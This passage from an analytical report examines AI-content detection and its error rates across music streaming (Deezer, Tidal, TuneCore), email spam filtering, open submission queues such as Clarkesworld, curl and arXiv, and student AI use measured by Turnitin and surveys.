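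Since July 2026, a flag can also lead to deletion under the rules on fraud and unplayed tracks. When a musician with a small audience is wrongly flagged, the song drops out of recommendations, fewer people find it, and Deezer can delete it after six months without a play. A single play, even by the musician, would apparently prevent this, but a musician who didn't know about the rule or hadn't noticed the tag would have no reason to play the song for that purpose.

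凤凰网's *当“疑似AI”成为原罪，音乐人如何自证清白？* (2026), a Chinese news article about musicians suspected of using AI, points out that an artist may never learn that a platform has stopped recommending a song, and can hardly prove that a drop in plays came from one algorithmic decision. A service that judged its detector by complaints would therefore underestimate errors that only reduce a song's exposure.

By the end of 2026, Deezer plans to add a switch that removes AI-generated tracks and albums, and the artists behind them, from a user's search results. In Wendel's report on the 2026 Deezer and Ipsos survey of 9,000 people, 41% of streaming users said they would like to filter out fully AI-generated music. If all of them used the switch, about two in five listeners could be unable to find a wrongly flagged artist by search.

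The switch won't cover songs made with some AI assistance, which Lanternier says are harder to detect. Yet 80% of people surveyed want labels on AI-assisted music as well as fully AI-generated music. A listener who turns the switch on will still hear songs with generated parts and may assume that the remaining music is entirely human.

### Deezer's error rates applied to its own uploads

Suppose that Deezer receives 90,000 tracks of each kind a day. At its stated miss rate of 0.2%, which it also advertises as 99.8% accuracy, it would miss about 180 AI tracks, and the number of human tracks it flags would depend on the false-positive rate as follows:

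| False-positive rate | Human tracks flagged per day | Human tracks flagged per year | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (the most that Deezer claims) | 9 | 3,300 | 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 33,000 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 900 | 330,000 | 99.0% |
| 4.7% | 4,230 | 1.5 million | 95.5% |

The last row uses the rate measured for another commercial detector, Ircam Amplify, which flagged 7 of 150 human songs as AI-generated in an experiment that 凤凰网 describes.

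Precision barely changes between the first and third rows, although the number of wrongly flagged songs grows a hundredfold. To support its claim, Deezer would therefore have to run the tool on tens of thousands of songs it knows are human-made, because showing that its flags are usually right isn't enough.

The only evidence that Deezer's detector wrongly flags at most 0.01% of human tracks comes from Deezer, which repeats the figure on its sales page, *Detect AI music*. Deezer also says that it has completed successful tests with Sacem, the French society that collects royalties for songwriters, and that Billboard uses the tool to identify AI tracks in its charts. It gives no error rate for either. The closest to an outside measurement is the *MUSEBENCH* test by Liu and colleagues, in which a copy of the method that Deezer's researchers published wrongly flagged 2% of human tracks, 200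 times the claimed maximum. Deezer's current tool may be much better than the published method, since the company has applied for patents on two detection methods and says that it has improved at recognizing generators it wasn't trained on.

Other vendors make similar claims from smaller samples. RTM Audio's detector wrongly flagged 5 of 8,236 finished recordings, or 0.06%, in the company's own tests, according to Wieduwilt, a journalist who covers AI music tools. The company estimates that the false positive rate could be as high as 0.14%. Even if the detector had flagged none of the recordings, the sample would have been too small to rule out a rate of 0.03%, three times Deezer's limit.

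The miss rate is also uncertain, because it describes only generators that the tool can recognize. The published method missed 97% of tracks from one generator it had not been trained on. If 6% of AI uploads came from generators whose tracks Deezer's tool misses 90% of the time, it would miss about 5,000 tracks a day instead of 180. Users would take those tracks for human music, and Deezer would count them as human.

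If a musician loses a hundred times as much from a deletion as from a tag, deleting nine human songs a day does as much damage as tagging 900. When a service moves from tags to deletion without improving its detector, each mistake does more harm even though the error rates stay the same.

### What listeners have in their playlists

The tag matters most to people when they play a song, and few plays are of AI music. If AI tracks make up 1% of streams and the false-positive rate is 0.01%, 99% of the plays that carry a tag are of AI music. With a false-positive rate of 1%, only half would be, although 99% of the tags on new uploads would still be correct. These figures assume that the detector wrongly flags popular songs as often as obscure ones, which is probably too pessimistic, since somebody would soon notice a wrong tag on a famous song.

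The finding that nearly 57% of people who joined Deezer in October 2026 already had AI music in their playlists is also sensitive to small error rates, because it counts anyone with at least one flagged track. Suppose each person brought 500 songs. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.17% of songs at random, 57% of people would have at least one flagged song even if none of the music was AI-generated. At Deezer's claimed error rate of 0.01%, wrong flags would affect only about 5% of people, and nearly all of the 57% would actually have AI music.

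By the same arithmetic, if the flags are right, AI tracks could make up as little as 0.17% of the songs in these playlists, even if most new users have some AI music.

The change over time is better evidence. In June, Deezer reported that 43% of people switching from another service had AI tracks in their playlists. If the detector and the size of people's playlists stayed about the same, wrong flags would add about the same amount to both figures and could not explain a rise of 14 percentage points. Most of the increase therefore probably comes from more AI music in playlists.

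The 74% of streaming users who believe they have no AI music come from a survey in eight countries, while the 57% who have some are from a group that had just moved to a service known for labeling AI music. Because the groups differ, the two figures don't prove that many listeners are mistaken. If both figures held for the same group, at least 31% of its members would be wrong.

### Musicians who report wrong flags

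Independent musicians cannot upload directly to most streaming services. They pay a distributor such as DistroKid or TuneCore to deliver their songs and collect the royalties (Gouveia, 2026, *The AI Purge Has Begun*). A song that the distributor rejects reaches none of the services.

In October 2025, Michigan Public (2025) reported that distributors often passed songs on without any authentication. In April 2026, Believe, which owns TuneCore, announced that it would use detection technology to block music made with unlicensed generative models. According to 凤凰网, a song may be ineligible even if AI contributed only part of it.

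That month TuneCore flagged new music by Zao, an American metalcore band that had used it for more than ten years. The band published its recording session in response. Heaven's Metal Magazine's *ZAO Flagged for Generative AI* (2026) describes drifting timing, audible breaths, drums recorded separately from cymbals, and no click track to keep time. At first the band could not reach anyone at TuneCore who could explain the flag, and it considered releasing the record only on vinyl. TuneCore resolved the problem after the public complaint drew attention. Metal Anarchy's *Zao* (2026) notes that the reason for the flag is still unclear, but the session files and TuneCore's reversal make a mistaken flag by far the most likely explanation.

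TuneCore refused to distribute *So Many Roads*, an album by the veteran Jamaican dancehall artist Papa Michigan, after finding "indicators suggesting the use of generative AI tools" in one song. Jamaica Gleaner's *AI false positive becoming more common in music* (2026) reports that Michigan appealed, stated that the song was entirely human-made, and asked for a person to review it. He then released the album without the song on August 14. He has shown the studio and the musicians who played on the track, so his account is credible, but TuneCore has not confirmed an error.

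Rejecting a whole album because one track is flagged makes false positives more likely. If errors are independent and the detector has a 1% false-positive rate, about 11% of 12-track human albums would have at least one flagged track. At a 4.7% rate, 44% would. Deezer's practice of judging albums as a whole reduces false positives, at least on longer records.

Evon Mullings, general manager of the Jamaica Music Society, told the newspaper that rejections of human-made music were becoming more common. He advised producers to check for drums locked perfectly to a grid and heavily processed vocals, which detectors might mistake for machine output. His advice may help in some genres, but it does not explain the Zao case, because the band had done neither.

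Electronic music uses these techniques by design, and *False Positives from AI Detection Tools Threaten the Indie Musicians* (Boisvert, 2026) reports that it draws the most false positives, including on tracks from the 1980s. The source of the audio can also change a detector's result. In June 2026 the German musician André Grafert released 23 covers of songs by the Swedish electronic band Twice a Man, which he says he made without generative AI. SubmitHub's detector flagged all 23 as AI-generated or AI-assisted, and several other tools gave similar results on a sample. A music publicity firm then tested the band's own recordings from 1982 to 1986. SubmitHub flagged seven of them when the audio came from YouTube, but judged the same seven songs human when it came from Spotify.

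The seven flags are certainly errors, because nobody had an AI music generator in the 1980s. SubmitHub replied that low-quality YouTube files can cause misjudgments. The comparison supports that explanation, since the songs were the same and only the files differed, but it doesn't explain the results for the covers. The test included only one band, chosen after a dispute, so it can't show how often SubmitHub flags electronic music in general.

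Dates also help in judging a complaint about the Chinese service QQ Music. In September 2026 a producer who works with VOCALOID, a singing synthesizer much older than today's song generators, said that QQ Music had labeled several songs as AI-generated, including one from 2016. The producer submitted the separate recorded parts for some of them, and QQ Music asked for more proof. Singing software that predates generative AI is a natural source of false flags because its voices are synthetic.

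A label can also mislead when the detector is right. When the singer Huang Tingting released a song that September, her music platform automatically marked it as AI-assisted. Her studio said that people had written and sung it, and that AI had only processed the audio of the arrangement at a late stage. Listeners could not tell from the label whether AI had cleaned up a recording or written the tune.

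People falsely accuse musicians of using AI even without detection software. Lee Neitzel, an American musician with more than 30 years of experience, remade a song first released in 2010 and asked 210 strangers for feedback. About 10% mentioned AI, and some doubted that Neitzel had written the song.

These cases can't be used to estimate how often human musicians are flagged, because nobody knows how many others had the same experience. Zao had fans and a music press to take up its complaint, but an unknown musician whose song fails the same check may give up. Some people who complain may also have used AI. Even at the false-positive rate Deezer claims, a service with 90,000 human uploads a day would wrongly flag about 3,300 songs a year, so a few dozen published complaints could occur with either an excellent detector or a poor one.

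### Removals with other causes

In September 2026 Universal Music Group sued DistroKid in the United States, accusing it of distributing copyright-infringing recordings and low-quality AI-generated content. DistroKid denies the claims. The following month Gouveia accused DistroKid of deleting real artists' music because its software can't distinguish human musicians from AI.

Some of these removals may be detector errors, but a distributor facing a copyright lawsuit has other reasons to take songs down. It might act on a sample that somebody else owns, a title that resembles a famous song, or a complaint from a label. Removing a musician's own recording for one of these reasons is unjust, but counting it as a false positive would overstate the detector's error rate. A distributor can also remove a release because it suspects fake streams, without anyone having analyzed the sound. Classifying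 a removal therefore requires the distributor's stated reason. TuneCore gave Papa Michigan one, so that case belongs with the detector disputes.

Complaints about Bandcamp, a site where fans buy music directly from artists, are similarly mixed. Bandcamp banned music made wholly or substantially by AI, and Side-Line's *After Bandcamp's 'No AI' ban* collects reports of deleted accounts. One artist admits having tested AI vocal tools and blames malicious reports from other users. Another says Bandcamp deleted a catalogue made entirely by people. In a third case, an album vanished from the site, but there is no proof that Bandcamp removed it.

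Boisvert says the ban began in June 2026, while Boles (2026), in *Tidal bans fully AI-generated music from December 9*, says it began in January. January is almost certainly correct, since Side-Line's article on the ban's consequences was already online in April.

### How other services treat a flag

Detection now leads to very different outcomes depending on where a song ends up:

| Company | Treatment of AI-generated music |
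|---|---|
| Apple Music | Introducing a visible "Made With AI" label |
| Spotify | Lets artists block AI uploads under their names, puts a badge on AI artist profiles, and removes spam from recommendations |
| Deezer | Tags it, stops recommending it, and deletes it if it is unplayed or used for fraud |
| Tidal | Tags it and pays no royalties since June 2026, deletes it from December 9 |
| Bandcamp | Bans music made wholly or substantially by AI |
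| TuneCore | Blocks music made with unlicensed generators |

Spotify's policy differs from the others, most of which Boles describes, because it targets spam. Holt (2026) reports in *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem* that the company removed 50 million tracks from recommendations without necessarily deleting them, and Venable cites an earlier figure of more than 75 million spam tracks removed in a year. Spam includes human-made tracks, such as very short ones uploaded to collect royalties, so neither number measures the share of Spotify's music that is AI-generated. A rule against spam also spares honest musicians who use AI, and it doesn't depend on a detector to establish who made a song.

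SubmitHub, which sells music promotion rather than streaming, plans to block tracks from its main services if its detector scores them as at least 85% likely to be AI-generated. Hypebot reported the plan under the headline *SubmitHub Will Give Up 10% of Its Revenue* (2026). SubmitHub's *How do you decide a song is 85% AI?* explains that the score blends two models, one that examines the frequencies in the audio and one that follows how the music changes over time. The score also combines the likelihood that a track is fully AI-generated with the likelihood that it is AI music that people have processed. A musician who reworked a generated track could therefore be blocked alongside someone who uploaded it unchanged.

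Tidal has the strictest policy of the large services. It will reject wholly AI-generated music from distributors and delete what it already holds, an estimated 29 million tracks, by early 2027. Songs that people made with AI assistance can stay. Boles notes that none of the press reports on the ban describes an appeals process for artists whose music Tidal removes by mistake.

According to Houghton, Ircam Amplify claims a false-positive rate below 0.02%. At 0.02%, the detector would wrongly reject about 22 of the roughly 110,000 human songs delivered each day. Outside tests found much higher rates, including the 7 in 150 mentioned earlier (with an uncertainty range of about 2% to 9%) and 9% on *MUSEBENCH*. Later versions of the detector may be better, and test collections may be harder to classify than ordinary uploads.

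Deleting tracks from the existing catalogue is riskier because human music is far more common there. Tidal's 27 million tagged tracks make up 6.3% of its catalogue, which implies about 400 million human tracks. With a false positive rate of 0.02%, the detector would wrongly flag up to 80,000 of them. With a rate of 1%, it would wrongly flag 4 million, and about 15% of the tracks marked for deletion would be human, compared with just over 1% of the new deliveries it rejects. A rate of 9% is impossible if Tidal scanned its whole catalogue, because the errors alone would outnumber the tracks it tagged.

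Tidal could avoid much of this risk without improving the detector. A service knows when it received each track, and an uploader can't change that date. Exempting everything that arrived before capable music generators existed would protect most of those 400 million songs and miss almost no AI music. Tidal would still need to check the original release of old recordings that labels have delivered again since then, and musicians with new work would still depend on the detector.

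## Email spam and open submission queues

Email providers dealt with mostly unwanted items long before music services did. More than half of all email was spam for most of the past twenty years, yet businesses still rely on email.

### How much email is spam

Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing in 2025* reports that spam made up 44.99% of global email, down 2.28 percentage points from 2024. The security company's yearly figure was about 80% in 2011, 67% in 2014, 57% in 2017 and 50% in 2020, and it has stayed between 45% and 49% since then. Spam still exceeds half of email in some months, most recently November (52.87%) and December 2025 (51.80%).

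These are shares of the mail that Kaspersky's products examined. Kaspersky (2026) counts unwanted advertising, scams, phishing and messages with malware as spam. Statista's *Spam share of global email traffic 2011-2023* (2024), which republishes the series, says it is based on the spam that Kaspersky's products encountered and filtered. Like Deezer's upload figure, the series counts what one company's detector flagged.

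Other companies count differently and get higher figures. Symantec's MessageLabs service, which filtered mail for businesses, reported about 89% for 2010. Cisco's Talos group reported around 85% in 2020, when Kaspersky's figure was 50%. Receiving servers reject a lot of spam based on the machine sending it, before any text arrives. Counting those attempts gives a much higher figure than counting only accepted messages, which probably explains most of the gap.

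### From the sending server to the inbox

A receiving server first compares the internet address of the sending machine with lists of known spam sources, and may refuse the connection. It then checks whether the message comes from the domain it claims, which is the part of an email address after the @ sign. The original email protocol has no such check, so anyone could write a bank's address in the From line. Three later standards close this gap:

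- **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework) lets the owner of a domain publish a list of the machines that may send its mail. The receiver checks whether the connecting machine is on the list.
- **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a cryptographic signature to each message. The receiver verifies it with a key that the signing domain publishes, which shows that the domain took responsibility for the message and that nobody changed the signed parts on the way.
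- **DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) ties the other two to the address the reader sees. SPF checks a return address that most mail programs hide, and a DKIM signature can belong to any domain. Under DMARC, at least one of the two has to pass for the domain in the From line. The domain's owner also publishes a request to deliver, quarantine or reject mail that fails.

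A spammer can register a domain and authenticate its mail, so passing these checks doesn't show that anybody wants the message. But the checks make it hard to send mail under someone else's domain, so a provider can track how often people report each domain's mail as spam. This history, the domain's reputation, combines evidence from many messages, much as a music service can combine a detector's verdicts across an account.

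A sender's reputation works as a base rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a message contains features five times as common in spam as in wanted mail. If 1% of the sender's past mail was spam, the chance that this message is spam is about 5%, and it would reach the inbox. If the same message comes from a new domain, and 80% of mail from new domains is spam, the chance is about 95%, and it would go to the spam folder.

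A content filter learns from past mail which words, links and layouts are more common in spam. It adds these features up to a score for each message and, as *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) describes, treats messages above a threshold as spam. Most of these go to a spam folder, where the recipient can find them for some weeks. The recipient can move a message back with a click, which also reports the error to the provider.

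Since February 2024, Google has required anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses to use all three authentication standards. Bulk senders must also let people unsubscribe from marketing mail with one click and keep spam reports below 0.3% of delivered messages. Yahoo introduced similar rules at the same time. Google later said that unauthenticated mail to Gmail fell by about 65% in 2024. The rules apply equally to mail written by people and by models.

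### Wanted mail in the spam folder

Google claims to stop 99.9% of spam. In 2015 it also said that less than 0.05% of wanted mail ended up in Gmail's spam folder. At a rate of 0.05%, someone who gets 30 wanted messages a day would have five or six a year sent to spam. No outside measurement covers Gmail as a whole. If both figures held and spam made up 45% of incoming mail, more than 99.9% of the messages in the spam folder would be spam, and less than 0.1% of those in the inbox would be. If spam made up 85% of incoming mail, about 0.6% of the inbox would be spam.

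Filter errors fall more heavily on new and small senders. A large company has years of good reputation, while a new shop or a person who runs a private mail server starts with none and looks to a filter like the many spammers who register new domains. On a small mailing list, a single complaint can also produce a high complaint rate. If a club sends a newsletter to 200 members and one of them presses "report spam" instead of unsubscribing, the complaint rate for that mailing is 0.5%. Google's 0.3% limit applies to bulk senders, but any system that judges reputation from reports has little other data on such a club.

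The sender often doesn't find out that a legitimate message was filtered as spam. A server that refuses a connection returns an error, but the sender gets no notice when a message goes to the spam folder. Recovery is easy only if the recipient thinks to look there, which most people will do for a missing password reset but few will do for a letter from a stranger.

Filters tend to accept mail from established senders, and spammers exploit this. Kaspersky reports that in 2025 spammers entered fraudulent text into Google Forms and gave the victim's email address as their own. Google's servers then sent the victim a notification containing the text, and most filters accepted it as authentic. Spammers did much the same with invitations from OpenAI's developer platform, putting their message in the organization name field.

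### What AI-written spam has changed

By Kaspersky's count, spam made up about 49% of email in 2022 and 45% in 2025, so its share did not grow as text generators spread. In 2025 the company blocked 554 million attempts to open phishing links, which trick people into giving away passwords or payment details. The rate was fairly steady through the year. Writing was never a large cost for bulk spammers, because one text could go to millions of people.

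Spear phishing took a lot of work because the attacker researches one person and writes to them specifically. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) used five families of language models to write such emails from people's public social media posts. Automated judges scored the emails 75% to 92% for personalization, compared with 8.6% for real phishing emails collected by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. The paper attributes most of the advantage to the social media details and less to fluent writing.

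The comparison shows what attackers could do with these tools, but it is weaker evidence of what they are doing, partly because people report the phishing emails they notice, and they are more likely to miss a well-personalized one.

*A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) cites an experiment in which model-written phishing was as effective as phishing written by people, and nearly 10% of recipients gave away their login details. The same paper cites a classifier trained only on older phishing and harmless mail, which still reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and detection rate) of 91% on 333 model-written spear-phishing emails. The test was small, but the result is encouraging for filters that check what the reader is being asked to do, since a model-written scam still has to request a password or payment.

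### Where the comparison with email breaks down

Spam is mail that the recipient doesn't want, whether a person or a model wrote it. A filter that flagged machine-written mail would block a dentist's welcome reminder if a model wrote it and let through an unwanted sales pitch if a person typed it, even if the filter always identified the writer correctly.

Because this definition makes spam a matter of the recipient's opinion, a recipient who presses "report spam" is nearly always right. Email providers get huge numbers of these labels every day and can use them to retrain filters and estimate how much spam they miss. AI detection lacks labels of this kind. Listeners, for example, can't supply them if they can't hear whether a song is AI-generated.

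Spammers also need domains, which build a reputation slowly and lose it quickly. Many other platforms let a banned person open a new account in minutes.

A platform that wants to keep out unwanted or fraudulent material can therefore borrow most of these methods, as Spotify does when it targets spam rather than AI music. They are much less useful to a platform that promises its users human work.

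The other large difference is reading time. Deleting a spam message takes a second or two, but magazines, software projects and preprint servers invite strangers to send work that somebody has to read, which can take minutes or days per item.

### How long a genuine item waits

Suppose an editorial team can handle 50 items a day and receives 30 genuine ones. If items arrive at random and take varying times to read, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average time from arrival to decision as 1/(μ − λ) days, where μ is the number of items the team can handle per day and λ is the number that arrive. With only the 30 genuine items, that is 1/20 of a day. The formula holds only while λ is less than μ. When λ exceeds μ, the backlog grows every day, and an item that arrives t days into the overload waits about t × (λ/μ − 1) days.

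| Synthetic items a day | Synthetic share | Wait for a genuine item |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.05 days |
| 10 | 25% | 0.1 days |
| 19 | 39% | 1 day |
| 30 | 50% | 6 days after a month, 73 days after a year |
| 270 | 90% | 150 days after a month, 5 years after a year |

The team hardly notices the first ten synthetic items, but its spare capacity runs out at 20, even though it still receives the same 30 genuine items and works the same hours. A team with less spare capacity would reach that point at a lower synthetic share.

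A detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate, placed in front of the queue in the last row, lets through about 43 items a day and cuts the wait to 0.15 days. It also flags about 110 genuine items a year, mixed in with about 257 flagged items a day. The team's remaining capacity would let it read fewer than 3% of the flagged items, so a wrongly flagged story would have almost no chance of being recovered. An email spam folder works because it is small and its owner knows which messages might be missing from the inbox.

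A limit on submissions per person needs no detector. If the 270 synthetic items come from 90 people who each send three a day, a limit of two a month cuts them to six a day, and the wait falls to 0.07 days. The 90 people would need 4,050 accounts to keep sending 270 items a day. The limit does nothing if accounts are free and unlimited, and it also stops a genuine writer with three stories ready from sending them all in one month.

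### Clarkesworld's closure in 2023

The best-known early case is *Clarkesworld*, an American science fiction magazine that pays by the word and takes stories from anyone. By February 20, 2023, it had received about 700 genuine stories that month and 500 that its editor, Neil Clarke, judged to be machine-written, or about 42% of the total. Many of the machine-written stories came from people who had read online that they could make easy money with a chatbot. Clarke closed submissions that day and reopened them in March with new checks for suspicious entries.

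The closure shut out both beginners and established authors, but only for about three weeks. Clarke worried more about permanent barriers. A reading fee would have deterred many of the senders, but he refused to charge one because it would also keep out genuine writers who couldn't afford it. Commercial identity checks cost more than a small magazine could afford and did not work in every country. He expected such measures to hurt new writers and those outside the rich English-speaking countries most.

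### curl's vulnerability reports

curl is a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. From 2019 it paid rewards, or bounties, to people who reported security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project, says in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that it paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. For years more than 15% of reports were genuine vulnerabilities. In 2025 the rate fell below 5%, as people sent in reports in which a model had made up functions, crashes and error logs.

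Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, counted three or four reports a week for a security team of seven. That is few compared with the submissions a music service receives, but several people had to look at each report, and assessing it took from hours to days.

Stenberg first tried to find out which reports came from AI. According to the Linux news site LWN, a form that asked reporters to declare AI use worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could return the next day with new accounts, and public shaming helped only somewhat. The project ended the bounty on January 31, 2026.

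Stenberg had decided against charging a fee because international payments and refunds would create more work and some people with genuine findings would stay away. The size of the rewards suggests that a small fee might have done little to deter careless reports. Confirmed vulnerabilities earned about $1,150 on average, so a report with a 5% chance of success had an expected payout of about $57. Careless senders had worse odds, but they used a model to do nearly all of the work. Ending the reward removed the financial incentive without charging anyone. It also ended a source of income for independent researchers who had submitted good reports.

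Reports dropped off at first, then came back in greater numbers even with no reward. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026) reports about twice the volume of 2025, with 15% to 16% confirmed as vulnerabilities. Nearly all the reports used AI. The end of the bounty can't fully explain the improvement, since maintainers of more than twenty other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend. Better models are the more likely cause.

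By October, Stenberg (2026) was reporting in *ignore the slop* that invented reports had been practically gone since spring and that all of the hundreds of reports received in recent months had involved AI. A perfect AI detector would now flag every report, including those describing real vulnerabilities, so it would not help the team sort them. Refusing AI-assisted reports would leave users exposed to flaws that somebody had already found.

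The workload grew as the reports improved, because a plausible report takes longer to assess than an obvious fake. According to Stenberg's newsletter of October 24, about ten new reports arrived per day during one week that month. If each took one person a working day, the team would have needed 14 people assessing reports full-time.

Producing reports costs far less than reviewing them. In an October 6 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) quoted figures from the company Contrast Security, whose AI scan of a large application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

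curl has since rationed its attention in other ways. It accepted no vulnerability reports at all in July 2026. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg describes the break as a great relief with almost no drawbacks, though he expected a backlog afterwards. Since late October, people must report low- and medium-severity flaws on a public tracker, where outsiders can help assess them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, concedes that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit those flaws. Each contributor may also have only two proposed code changes open at once, whether or not they use AI.

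Under all of these measures, newcomers can still report a flaw without a fee or a sponsor. However, the public tracker does not reduce the work per report. It received more than 50 reports in its first weeks, plus 45 findings from a scanning program run by Anthropic. According to the November 14 newsletter, the team had confirmed five of the 45 as vulnerabilities, and almost all the rest were ordinary bugs.

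### arXiv's limits and endorsements

arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, relies on volunteer moderators to check that submissions meet basic standards. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions took eight years to double the first time and two years the second. The latest month also produced almost 9,000 support tickets, about one for every 4.5 submissions.

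Since October 1, arXiv has let each person submit at most two papers per calendar month and have at most three under consideration at once. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small proportion of authors send large numbers of poor papers, and that good ones can wait days or weeks as a result. If so, the limit should shorten the queue much as it did in the example above. arXiv calls the limit a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools.

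The limit applies to whoever submits the paper, so telescoper (2026), an astrophysics blog, expects members of large collaborations to take turns submitting, which people who work alone can't do. According to Avasthi (2026), rejected submissions also count toward the total. Avasthi objects that volunteer moderators' time now determines how much science enters the record, and that researchers with AI tools can honestly produce results faster than before. That is a fair description of the policy, but without a limit, moderators' time would still limit how quickly papers get through, and the delay would affect everyone.

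arXiv made several earlier changes, and the one that affects newcomers most came in January 2026. Until then, an academic email address was enough for a first submission. Now first-time submitters need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. A doctoral student can usually ask a supervisor. An independent researcher may know nobody to ask, and in *Open Letter* (2026) one such researcher describes asking for an accommodation on grounds of disability and being told that arXiv could not make exceptions.

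Endorsement also makes the monthly limit harder to evade, because someone must vouch for each new account. curl could not enforce its bans because it had no such requirement. But endorsement makes it harder for newcomers to submit, just as owners of new domains have more trouble getting their email delivered.

arXiv also suspends authors for a year if a paper contains unchecked model output. CERN Courier (2026) quotes its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, as requiring "incontrovertible evidence", such as citations of papers that don't exist or a model's leftover instructions to fill in real numbers. A moderator can look up a reference, so this test should wrongly accuse far fewer people than a detector's score would. It catches only careless authors, though, and looking up references takes time too. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'*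 cites a study that found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted to four preprint servers in 2025.

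## Academic work, where AI use is common and misconduct is hard to define

arXiv can limit how many papers each person submits, but a university has to read and grade whatever its students hand in. It also can't treat AI use as misconduct in itself, because nearly all students use AI and many courses allow some of it.

### How many students use AI, and for what

In a December 2025 poll of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates, 94% had used generative AI to prepare assessed work, most often to explain concepts (Stephenson and Armstrong, *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, 2026). A quarter had edited generated text and put it into an assignment, and 12% had included generated text directly, up from 3% two years earlier.

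Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026), in *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,003 US college students between June and September 2026. Whitford (2026), in *Students Say They Don’t Use AI in Harmful Ways, but Peers Do*, reports that 23% said they used AI to draft essays and 8% said they pasted AI text into assignments with little editing or reflection. When asked about their peers, 54% said their peers drafted essays with AI and 50% said their peers pasted in AI text.

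Students may be hiding their own cheating or overestimating other people's. When asked about their peers, they may also have reported the worst behavior they had seen in anyone. If 8% of students paste in AI text, someone who knows the habits of eight classmates has about a 49% chance of knowing at least one who does. But students can't have answered every question that way. About 61% said they used AI to explain difficult concepts, so almost all of them would have known a peer who did, yet only 58% said their peers did.

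Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI detection software to universities, counts papers instead of people. According to its *US Higher Education Students Outsourcing Writing to AI at Twice the Rate* (2026), 19.4% of the 33 million papers it received from US universities between October 2025 and April 2026 had an AI score above 80%. Times Higher Education's *AI usage higher among American students, finds Turnitin* (2026) reports that the detector found at least some AI writing in about half of US papers, and Jha's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (2026) gives 53.6% for Australia.

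| What counts as AI use | Items counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any help with assessed work | UK students | 94% |
| Some AI writing, by Turnitin's count | US papers | About 50% |
| Generated text that the student then edited | UK students | 25% |
| Essays drafted with AI | US students | 23% |
| Turnitin score above 80% | US papers | 19.4% |
| Generated text included directly | UK students | 12% |
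| Turnitin score above 80% | UK papers | 9.8% |
| Text pasted in with little editing | US students | 8% |

The student figures count anyone who has used AI in a given way even once, so the share of papers written that way should be lower than the share of students who admit to it. In the US it is higher. Even if the 8% of students who admit to pasting in AI text did so in every paper, and wrote as many papers as other students, they would account for less than half of the papers that score above 80%. Either students underreport, or many of the high-scoring papers are AI drafts that students edited and didn't think of as pasted.

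Turnitin (2026) reports that about 15% of essays have scored above 80% on its detector since October 2025, up from 3% when the detector launched in April 2023. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, because the newer figure comes from a newer version of the detector.

### What a flag proves under different rules

Universities also disagree about which of these uses are wrong. Gallup's *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits* found that 57% of US students use AI in their coursework at least weekly. Route Fifty's *Surveys highlight AI’s growth, uncertain future in higher education* (2026) reports that 53% of students in the same research said their institution discourages or bans it. British students split almost evenly on whether their university encourages them to use AI, and about 15% think it is acceptable to put generated text directly into assessed work.

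In a hypothetical set of 1,000 essays, students pasted generated text into 120, edited generated text into another 250, and used none in the other 630. A detector flags 95% of the first group, 60% of the second and 1% of the third, or about 270 essays. Generated text appears in 98% of the flagged essays, so nearly all of them break the rules in a course that bans it. In a course that allows students to edit generated text but not to paste it in, only 42% of the flagged essays break the rules. In a course that allows any declared use, a flagged essay breaks the rules only if the student used generated text without declaring it.

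*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* shows how much the labels matter on real work. It covers 7,462 applications from 2020 to 2025 to a US master's program in public policy that bans generative AI. The 2022 deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release, so the share of that year's essays that were flagged gives a false-positive rate. If that rate hasn't changed since, the last column below gives the largest share of the 2025 flags that could be wrong.

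| What counts as a flag | Essays flagged, 2022 | Essays flagged, 2025 | Applicants with a flagged essay, 2025 | Flags that could be wrong, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI", high confidence | 0.3% | 29.4% | 56.1% | 0.7% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "Mixed", any confidence | 1.6% | 53.7% | 75.6% | 1.4% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.1% | 23.2% | 45.9% | 0.3% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "Mixed" | 2.8% | 34.5% | 63.0% | 5.5% |

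Between 46% and 76% of applicants broke the program's rule, depending on the detector and the label. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of essays labeled "AI" or "Mixed" rose 8 percentage points by GPTZero's loosest count but fell 6 points by Pangram's.

The program bans all AI assistance, so "Mixed" essays violate the rule as much as fully generated ones do. To enforce its ban in full, the program would have to act on the "Mixed" label, which has the higher false-positive rate.

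Leftover text in the files can also affect the result. Before running the detectors, the researchers removed essay prompts, headers and formatting marks. This changed the label of 1,015 essays, or 2.7%, and 865 of those went from AI to non-AI. A university that uploads essays with the assignment question at the top may therefore get some flags unrelated to the student's writing.

### Writers of English as a second language

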